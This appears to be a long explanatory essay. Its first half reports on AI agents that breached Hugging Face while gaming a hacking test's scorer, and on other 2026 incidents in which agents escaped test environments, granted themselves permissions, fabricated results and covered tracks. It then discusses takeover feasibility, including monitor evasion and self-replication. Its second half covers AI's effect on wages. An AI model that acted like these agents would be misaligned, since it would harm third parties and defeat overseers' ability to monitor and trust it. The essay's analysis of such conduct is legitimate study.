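METR found that most agents in the attack already had a way to get the answers to the test and wanted information about the scorer, although early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier runs, and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining infrastructure or login details. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer.

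Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One refused to take part after recognising the activity as malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset through a hacked account. Another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first accepted. These objections rarely changed much. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

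No agent tried to alert a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it, and these either decided that reporting was not their job or saw no way to do it. Some instead posted their concerns on the message board, which they treated as an authority.

They also helped one another at their own expense. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, and several crashed or ended their own runs doing so. One was reluctant to give up a very large remaining budget until others persuaded it that it was unlikely to pass anyway, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had trained its agents to work together in some circumstances, which may partly explain this, but the investigation did not cover training.

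These sacrifices are hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation. The agents behaved more like teammates who cared about the team's result, or like a model imitating such teammates. The University of California researchers had seen a milder form of this loyalty in their staged scenes.

The investigators' account of the agents' motives has weaknesses. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made mistakes, and its summaries of the attackers' behaviour were sometimes too favourable to them. About 7 per cent of the records also contained faked entries. The investigators found only small, obvious tests that the agents meant for the imaginary examiner, but might have missed a skilful forgery.

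### Other incidents in 2026

AI agents had overstepped their limits before the attack on Hugging Face, though on a much smaller scale. In May, METR published a report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. They broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. Anthropic has also reported agents that escaped restrictions to cheat on tasks.

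Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during hacking tests. METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also improvised message boards in incidents.

We cannot tell from these 44 incidents whether this behaviour is common, because we don't know how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. But the incidents show that agents from several developers have broken rules outside experiments designed to tempt them.

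### A means or an end?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation for shutdown resistance does not fit the July attack well. Under ExploitGym's instructions, an agent had to use one particular flaw and would fail if it used anything else. The agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. Role-play is also a less convincing explanation than it was for the blackmail scene, because the computers were real and at least some agents wrote that they were. One described what it had found as a "massive real" breach of Hugging Face's security.

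The impossible tasks are a better explanation. METR thinks they drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat, much as blocking the approved procedure did in *Instrumental Choices*. That explains why the agents started looking, but not why they went as far as breaking into another company, which most people who cannot solve a problem at work would not do.

Before the July attack, Thorstad gave several reasons not to infer much from Palisade's results. The models in that experiment did no significant harm, clearer instructions largely solved the problem, and the resistance that remained came mostly from Grok 4. The attack has weakened the first two reasons, since the agents broke into a real company and their instructions were clear. His caution about generalising still applies, because about 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI never intended to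 release and describes as highly persistent.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, drew a much more alarming conclusion in a personal essay published after the report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Earlier cases typically involved one agent that altered a test or looked up an answer, whereas in this attack hundreds of agents organised research, recruited volunteers and tampered with records over several days.

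Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within six months, meaning copies that keep running inside an AI company without its knowledge. She describes a takeover as a longer process and does not predict one in that time. The copies would draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company and later governments handed more and more of their work to AI. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but she thinks they could have hidden if they had been concerned about people rather than an automated scorer.

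A sceptic can accept all of these facts and still attribute them to a badly run test. OpenAI gave very persistent agents impossible hacking tasks and left them connected to software it already knew other agents had abused. The agents then kept trying to pass, as they had been trained to do. On this view, "50 per cent of the way" means little, because the agents had become better at cheating without acquiring any aim beyond the test.

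Several details count against a power-seeking motive. The agent that did much of the organising hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When others found no connection, it apparently lost interest in the attack, although its run ended soon afterwards and the investigators could not be sure. Another agent set up a risky experiment on the scorer, then removed it because the experiment might spoil that agent's own chance of passing. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had less reason to stop in either case.

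But agents can build up power that outlasts their tasks even if none of them wants power for its own sake. Two thirds of the agents in METR's sample were interested in infrastructure or login details beyond any immediate use. They shared what they found and wrote about making the whole group more capable. After the period METR studied, new agents discovered the board and adopted a method the earlier agents had invented for proving their identity. A permanent hidden foothold would help every later agent pass its tests, so agents that cared only about passing would have some reason to create one. The disagreement with Cotra is therefore partly about how ambitious an agent can become when it cares only about its task, and she does not need to show that the agents sought power as a final goal.

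Researchers could test this directly by giving the same research model hacking tasks that it can solve honestly and checking whether it still collects login details and recruits others. They could also vary how much harm the agents would have to do to pass, since METR did not investigate whether the agents would have gone further. Nobody can run these tests on the original model at present, as OpenAI says that it has deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers have no access.

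## Could an AI system that sought control get it?

Within days, Hugging Face locked out the AI agents that had broken into its systems. Holding power against the opposition of every government would be far harder than keeping that access, even for AI systems that sought power. How hard depends on what AI systems can do and what people let them do, and researchers can study both without settling what goals the systems have.

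### Strength in numbers

Bostrom's argument for takeover relies on a superintelligence, a machine so much more capable than people that it could invent new weapons, hack almost anything and persuade almost anyone. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argues that ordinary human ability would be enough. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person can do while working remotely from a computer, and assumes that it takes far more computing power to train than to run. The developer could use the computing power that trained the system to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

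The estimate depends on the ratio between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Running a copy could conceivably cost a hundred times what Karnofsky assumed, now that models write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Even then, the developer would have several million copies working around the clock. Actual numbers are much lower so far. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from February 2026, forecast that the AI workforce inside each leading company would grow to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

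Numbers alone would not give the copies power. Karnofsky explicitly assumes that they cooperate against humanity, because he wants to know whether such an attack could succeed. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. To win, the copies would have to keep running while people tried to switch them off, and they would need money and a great deal of computing power. They would also have to get people to work for them or manage without people, and eventually defeat or deter armies.

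### Staying in operation

METR's *Progress Report* (May 2026) found that agents inside four AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment" of the kind Cotra describes. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. The evidence for a motive was the agents' habit of breaking rules to finish hard tasks, as in the 44 incidents. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

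The AI systems' opportunity depended on how well the companies watched them. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to read his or her notes. Current models have to write such notes because they cannot reason at length without using text. This safeguard is a by-product of how today's models work, and a new design that reasoned without text would remove it.

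METR also found the agents much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at engineering. A hidden campaign would need all three. But METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

An AI system could also try to escape from the company's computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computers and passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running.

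The tests are simplified, and a real escape would require success at every stage without anyone noticing. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4). AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to escape in the real world. An AI system could try again, but each failure would give defenders another chance to detect it.

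An escaped model also needs computers to run on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may require specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware than smaller ones. An escaped copy of a leading model would therefore be fairly conspicuous, and a small model that was easier to hide would be less dangerous.

### Money and computing power

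AI agents could earn money by writing software or trading shares, or they could steal it. Their hacking skills have improved quickly. AISI estimates that one of its simulations, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

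These estimates could be too low, because AISI limits how much text a model may process in each test so that it can compare new models with old ones. But only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more. The simulated networks were also small, and nobody was defending them or looking for intruders. The models started with access to the networks and faced no penalty for setting off an alarm.

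Later results suggest that these omissions matter. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 per cent on individual network-attack challenges, up from 94 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that required evading detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. Astra did not break into any fully hardened target. Large banks and data centres, which hold much of the money and computing power that a takeover would require, are presumably defended more like the hardened targets than like AISI's undefended networks.

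### Getting people to help

An AI system without a body needs people who will sign leases, repair machines or ignore what it is doing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested persuasion in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinion 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did. AI shifted it 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

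The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made it write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

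In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7p. Among people the researchers questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

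Giving away a few pence of a windfall is very different from betraying one's country. An AI seeking accomplices would not need to persuade the average person, though, and could also use money or threats, as Karnofsky points out. If it approached a million people and one in ten thousand agreed to commit a serious crime, it would have a hundred accomplices. But if one in a hundred reported the approach, the police would have ten thousand reports.

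Asking openly for help is therefore risky, but a trusted assistant may not need to. A manager who approves a server purchase on an assistant's advice does not think of herself as an accomplice and has nothing to report. Assistants also talk to the same people every day, so they could renew a persuasive effect that fades after one conversation. Hackenburg and his colleagues did not test either situation, because their participants were paid survey-takers who did not know the persuader.

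### Physical force

This question has the least evidence. Karnofsky suggests that AI might use military equipment it already controls to attack the equipment's owners, put hidden controls into robots it helps to build, or make a deal with a government that wants its help. It might not need to conquer anyone at first. Many small countries survive because an attacker would lose too much, and a well-defended group of data centres might survive for the same reason.

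The nearest measurement is AISI's second simulated attack, which Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs machinery in factories and power stations. Disrupting a power station is much easier than keeping one running, and an AI that caused a long blackout would risk cutting off its own power. It could not use robots to replace the engineers, because robots still struggle with tasks such as making coffee.

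### When AI speeds up AI research

These measurements describe particular models, and the next ones may arrive sooner if AI helps to build them. AISI's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, describes a possible self-improvement loop like the one Good imagined in 1965, and warns that progress could then outpace people's ability to develop safeguards and measure what systems can do.

Suppose developers need six months to discover a dangerous tendency, find a remedy and test it. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 2.8 in those six months. If it doubles every two months, it grows eightfold, and by the time the remedy is ready, nobody may still be using the system it was made for.

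Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Yet it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings can be true because the work that AI does not speed up limits the overall gain (Amdahl's law). If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude also helps with work it does not lead, so the gain could be larger, but researchers still have to wait for computers to finish their experiments. The 26 per cent figure also calls for caution because Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

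METR assessed Anthropic in November, and its central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. The lower end fits Anthropic's finding fairly well, but the central estimate is harder to reconcile with it. Anthropic redacted part of the evidence, so outsiders cannot check it all.

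If METR is right, AI must have more than doubled the speed of the research work itself. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that progress also requires more chips and data, which AI assistance does not directly give a company, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. These limits make a doubling more impressive, but they also make a runaway loop harder to sustain.

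Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest model, each improvement causes another one *r* times as large. When *r* is less than 1, the total is 1/(1 − *r*) times the original improvement, and at *r* = 1 the improvements never die away. In this model, Naam's estimate puts *r* between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop adds only 11 to 25 per cent to each improvement. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. His estimate also predates METR's, which would suggest a stronger loop if it held up.

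In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a paper from the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But they worry about the access that research agents already have to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later AI systems. A misaligned agent might do the same without an attacker, and it would not need to escape or rent computers.

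### The gap between intelligence and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades. Factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain workers before electric motors made their factories much more productive. Hospitals, courts and armies will likewise have to change how they work before they can hand much over to AI, and will do so most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous.

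Narayanan and Kapoor also object to equating intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology and institutions have made people vastly more powerful. An AI would therefore face people equipped with AI of their own, along with laws, locks and armies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are some evidence against that prediction, but they don't refute it, because donating from a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

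They think keeping control mostly takes ordinary engineering and management. An organisation can give each system only the access it needs, keep records of what it does, and install automatic cut-offs. They also think a system must do well at many less important jobs before anybody trusts it to run something important. In those jobs, people would soon notice if it misread its instructions or ignored the purpose behind them.

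This argument is strong against a takeover by a clumsy machine, but weaker against one that behaves well only because it has not yet had a worthwhile chance to do otherwise. In Karnofsky's scenario, people put AI systems in charge of more and more because they work, while the systems wait for an opportunity to revolt. Millions of copies would have to keep this up through years of tests, which is hard to imagine with present models, given the poor stealth that METR observed. But Narayanan and Kapoor's precautions work only if organisations apply them, and OpenAI left its agents connected to software that other agents had already abused. Managers also have less reason to pay people to check a system once it has worked well for years.

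AI also depends on chips from a small number of factories and on large buildings that need electricity, cooling and repairs. If its intentions became obvious, people could shut down or attack the sites that held most of its servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would greatly reduce its numbers, so he thinks it would first need computers on property that people could not easily reach.

This dependence on human workers protects people better against extinction than against loss of control, because an AI that needed workers could take control and keep them working. People would also depend on AI once it was in general use. If the same systems managed a country's payments, hospitals and electricity, shutting them all down might kill people. A government that was only 20 per cent sure of a plot would hesitate to do it, and the delay would help an AI trying to avoid shutdown.

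Many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so one system that sought control would face others. AISI reports that defenders are already using AI to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Karnofsky argues, however, that a balance of power among AI systems would not protect people if the systems had more in common with each other than with people and joined forces.

Whether AI systems would join forces depends partly on how different they are. Suppose three AI monitors each miss a plot 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they may all miss it one time in ten. A government that wanted AI systems to check each other would therefore have a reason to buy them from different developers, even if a single supplier were cheaper. It would still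 have to worry about the loyalty between models that the California researchers observed.

A powerful AI might also prefer trade to war. War is expensive and uncertain, and even weak opponents can do a lot of damage when they are desperate. A system that wants computing power can earn money to buy it, and people could offer it electricity, maintenance and legal protection. By Tarsney's calculation, a machine whose prospects are already good without seizing power should attempt a takeover only if success is very likely.

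At present an AI system has little to trade with. It cannot legally own property or enforce a contract, and its developer can retrain or delete it despite any promise. Giving AI systems some secure rights might therefore make peace more attractive to them, but it would also give them the money and protected computers that Karnofsky thinks a takeover would require. Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer. Horses had steady work until engines became cheaper, and an AI that already ran the factories and power stations would need less from people every year.

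## Can machines leave people without paid work?

Machines have been taking over paid work for more than two centuries, yet most working-age adults in rich countries still have jobs, and those jobs pay far better than the ones that disappeared. Economists largely agree on why this happened, but they disagree about whether people would still have well-paid jobs if machines could do everything people can do.

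### Why automation has not ended employment

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper enters figures, checks them against receipts, chases late payments and handles suppliers' complaints. For each task, an employer uses a person or a machine, whichever costs less. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes three ways technology affects the demand for workers. Displacement lowers demand because machines take over tasks that people were paid to do. Higher productivity raises the demand for workers because cheaper goods leave customers with more to spend, some of it on things that people still make. Reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that employers hire people to do, also raises it.

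Suppose a workshop employs 50 people to cut cloth and 50 to sew shirts, and buys a machine that does all the cutting. Shirts become cheaper, sales rise by half, and the workshop needs 75 sewers. It then hires 15 people to maintain the machine and 10 to design patterns that nobody could have cut by hand, which brings employment back to 100. If sales had risen by only a fifth and no new tasks had appeared, the workshop would have needed 60 people, and the other 40 would have had to find work elsewhere.

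New tasks have been important historically. The economics blogger Noah Smith notes in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that neither "digital media marketing" nor "dance therapist" was a job in 1950. Almost everyone once farmed, and people now do far more varied work for more money. After inflation, the median American earned about 50 per cent more in 2022 than in 1974.

But the gains may not match the losses. Several years before ChatGPT, Acemoglu and Restrepo used US industry data to estimate the size of each effect. They found that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades because displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened and productivity growth had slowed.

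### The lump of labour and the horse

Economists often say that people who expect machines to use up all the work are committing the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed number of jobs. Millions of women took paid jobs in the twentieth century without putting millions of men out of work for good, because the women spent their earnings, which created more work.

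The number of jobs can grow, but that doesn't determine what they will pay. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, the economics researcher Matthew Barnett (2025) points out that a job can always exist if somebody will do it for little enough. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which in this debate means AI that can do every task people can do. People who lost their jobs to AGI could still find work, but it might pay less than the price of their food.

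Reinstatement also worked in the past because machines could not do the new tasks. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh argue that a new job usually combines old mental operations in a new way. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. A machine that could already do all of these could do the new job as soon as somebody invented it. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek said that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. Technology created them while human labour was the scarce input in production.

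In 1983, Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, expected human labour to lose its place in production just as horses had lost theirs in farming when tractors arrived. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960. Their numbers fell even though the economy needed far more hauling in 1960 than in 1900, because engines did the work.

The usual reply to the comparison with horses is that people are more adaptable, and that they own property and vote. Adaptability has protected workers from machines that each did one thing, but it would help much less against a machine that could learn a new trade as quickly as a person could. Property and votes can give people an income or legal protection, but they do not make anyone's labour more valuable.

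Smith explains more precisely what happened to the horses. They were still relatively good at pulling things, but they took up urban land and their keepers' time, both of which were more profitable in other uses once motor vehicles existed. On this account, human workers are in danger if they need the same scarce resource as the machines.

### An hour of computing and an hour of work

Smith bases his optimism on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for anybody else. A producer can have this advantage even if others are better at making everything. Smith uses the textbook example of an investor who types faster than his secretary but still pays the secretary to type, because typing would take time away from his deals.

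Now suppose that an hour of computing produces ten reports, and that a person produces one report an hour of the same quality. If an hour of computing costs P, a machine-made report costs P/10, so an employer will pay a person at most P/10 an hour. More generally:

highest wage = P × (person's output per hour ÷ computing's output per hour)

The employer will pay up to $100 for the person's work if computing costs $1,000 an hour, but no more than $3 if it costs $30, even though neither the person nor the machine has become better or worse at writing reports.

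Comparative advantage determines which job the person should take. Suppose the same hour of computing could run robots that inspect four buildings, while a person can inspect one. In the time an inspection takes, the machine could write two and a half reports and the person only one, so the person should inspect buildings. The highest wage is then a quarter of the price of that hour of computing, which is $250 when computing costs $1,000 and $7.50 when it costs $30. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something, so there is always some job worth offering them at some wage, but whether they can live on that wage depends on the price of computing. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes the same criticism of the optimists, that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

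Smith expects people to keep well-paid work because he expects computing power to stay scarce. In his example, one unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. The computer is five times as productive as the human doctor, but it produces $1,000 more in engineering than in medicine, so the human sees the patient. Replacing the human's work would take a fifth of the computing unit, which could produce $400 in engineering, so the human's fee could rise to $400 before anyone would gain by moving the computer to medicine. Smith imagines a society so rich that people readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

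Many readers told him that computing would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it to a minor task would keep rising "without limit". That confuses total spending on computing with the price of an hour of it. Spending can rise every year while the hourly price falls, as has happened with electric light. The formula depends on the hourly price and on how much work an hour of computing does. If better software raised the machine's output from 10 reports an hour to 100, the highest wage for writing reports would fall from $100 to $10, even if computing still cost $1,000 an hour.

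Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises measurements showing that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If AI could do an hour of human work for $100 today and the cost followed that trend, the same work would cost $7.70 after one year and 59 cents after two. However, the measurements cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and many jobs include tasks that AI cannot yet do.

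Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million copies of the leading models at once. That is equivalent to only 1 to 5 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers, although the copies can work around the clock. The same chips could run billions of copies of efficient open models. The scarcity Smith describes is therefore real for the best systems over the next year or two, but it is a poor basis for predicting wages in 2040.

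### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett thinks they could, because machines that fully replace workers amount to an enormous increase in the supply of labour. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b

where L is labour, K is capital (buildings, machines and other equipment), A is the level of technology, and a and b are positive numbers that add up to no more than 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by ten and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage returns to where it began.

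AI would help to build factories and invent things, so capital and technology would probably grow too, but land and some natural resources would not. Suppose land contributes a tenth of output, so that a is 0.6 and b is 0.3. When labour and capital both grow tenfold, the wage now falls by 21 per cent, and when both grow a thousandfold, it falls by half. Technology would have to double to offset that halving. Barnett expects technology to grow fast enough to offset falling wages for a while, perhaps for many years, but not indefinitely. Growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

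Before the Industrial Revolution, growing populations repeatedly pushed wages down to subsistence, the minimum a worker needs to stay alive. Wages could not stay below that level, because people starved and the shortage of workers raised wages again. If machines can replace every worker, wages can stay below subsistence, because owners will keep running the machines as long as the work earns enough to cover electricity and upkeep.

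The price of food matters as much as the price of computing. Suppose the land and energy that feed a worker for an hour could instead run a computer for an hour, and the computer would do ten times as much work. The computer's owner could outbid her for them, as motor vehicle users outbid horse owners for space in the city. Her wage might buy more films and clothes than ever, because machines would make them cheaply, but not enough food.

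Smith recognises this danger. When he reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had called well-paid work possible, not certain, and that it depended on a limit on AI that does not apply to people. He doubts that energy will be the main limit on computing growth, because chip factories are so expensive. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of building one doubles every four years. He also expects governments to intervene before people starve, and now favours legal limits on how much land and energy data centres can use. Barnett likewise says wages might hold up because laws protect human workers or because customers prefer them.

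Barnett puts the chance of wages crashing below subsistence at one in three within 20 years of his article and two in three within a century, but he calls these numbers guesses. His model cannot supply the timing, which depends on how soon AI can do all work and how long invention can offset the effects of scarcity. The argument is stronger about the distant future than about the next two decades.

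### What happens when machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how wages would change on the way to full automation. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine would need to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. They assume that a machine does any task it can do as well as a person would. They also assume that the tasks complement one another, so an economy cannot easily make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another.

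For example, suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers and 1,000 machines. If 80 tasks are automated, each has 12.5 machines, and each of the other 20 tasks has five workers. Labour is scarce, so a worker earns far more than a machine. If 91 tasks are automated, each has about 11 machines, and each of the remaining nine has about 11 workers. Labour is no longer scarce, so one more worker is worth no more than one more machine. In the simulation with these proportions, wages rise until machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent, reaching their lowest point while about a tenth of tasks still require people.

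More machines would postpone the fall in wages. With 10,000 machines, workers would stay scarce until 99 per cent of tasks were automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation, which crowds workers into fewer tasks, and investment, which gives each worker more machinery to work with. Korinek writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) that wages may fall if automation happens too fast, even if it is never complete.

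They simulated four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Tasks that machines take over | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise with output, at about 2 per cent a year |
| Slower path to AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Faster path to AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
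| Burst of automation | A large share within a few years, with a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then grow again from about year 9 |

With the numbers used in these simulations, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. At 15 per cent a year, wages grow only a third as fast, and above 18 per cent they collapse. The simulated economy can grow by 18 per cent a year, which no large country has sustained, so these thresholds are not forecasts. But they show why the same technology might raise wages if it arrived over fifty years and make them collapse if it arrived in five.

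When wages collapse in this model, they fall to what a machine earns its owner, which is about 64 per cent below the initial wage with Korinek and Suh's starting values. They then stay there while output keeps growing, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, shrinks towards zero. If the model also includes limits on land or minerals, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. But if it includes AI that automates research, technology improves quickly enough for wages to recover and rise, although the labour share still falls.

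### The value of a person in computing

In *We Won't be Missed*, Pascual Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all useful work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing grows without bound. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and food are likely examples. He calls other tasks supplementary because growth can continue without more of them, and suggests hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics as examples.

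In this model, machines eventually do at least part of every bottleneck task. If only people did one, its supply would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until somebody assigned computers to it. People can work alongside the machines, but their wage is then the price of the computing they save. As in the example of the reports, each person does the task that would take the most computing. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, because they do it so cheaply that replacing them would waste valuable computing. Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work to escape automation, but in his paper he says only that much of today's work might.

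Labour's share of income again falls towards zero as the supply of computing grows. If it would take H units of computing to replace the whole workforce, and the economy has Q units, labour receives at most H/(Q + H) of all income. This limit is half when the computers can do as much work as the workforce, and 1 per cent when they can do 99 times as much. At some point wages stop rising, while total income keeps growing with the supply of computing.

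Yet Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, also concludes that workers as a group will earn more than they did before AGI. He reasons that if they earned less, some of them could move to a zone without AI, produce what they did before, and be better off. In a competitive market such a gain would not go unused, so total wages cannot have fallen.

The argument holds only if the zone has everything the old economy had. As Restrepo says, it fails if production also requires land or energy, because the zone would have to buy them in competition with the machines. Barnett's pessimism starts from this problem. Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, which would limit the damage, but that is a judgement about technology and does not follow from his model.

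His comparison also looks better than it would to today's workers, because the economy before AGI in his proof has no computing and labour is its only input. Real workers already use a lot of machinery, which makes their labour more valuable. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation is the same as with no automation, and both are well below the wage under partial automation. The two papers' conclusions are therefore closer than they seem, since full automation might leave workers no poorer than if machines had never existed, but much poorer than they are now.

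How painful the change would be depends partly on whether computing or software limits automation. If computing is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually, total wages rise, and people have time to move between tasks. If computing is plentiful and software is the limit, a breakthrough can automate a line of work almost immediately. Workers with no other task left would see their pay drop to the price of the computing that replaced them. Smith also worries about reversals. If AI took over medicine for ten years and then became more valuable elsewhere, the medical schools might have closed by the time patients needed human doctors again.

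### Tasks that stay hard to automate

Machines may never do every task. The tasks that hold back the rest, which the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls weak links, limit growth in the way Amdahl's law describes. If a product requires ten tasks that each take a person an hour, and machines can do nine of them instantly at almost no cost, output per worker can rise at most tenfold.

The limit on growth benefits the workers. They now spend all their time on the tenth task, which accounts for almost the whole price of the product, so their wages could rise nearly tenfold. If a machine can later do the tenth task too, output can grow much further, but the wage falls to the price of the machine's time. High wages just before the last task is automated would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

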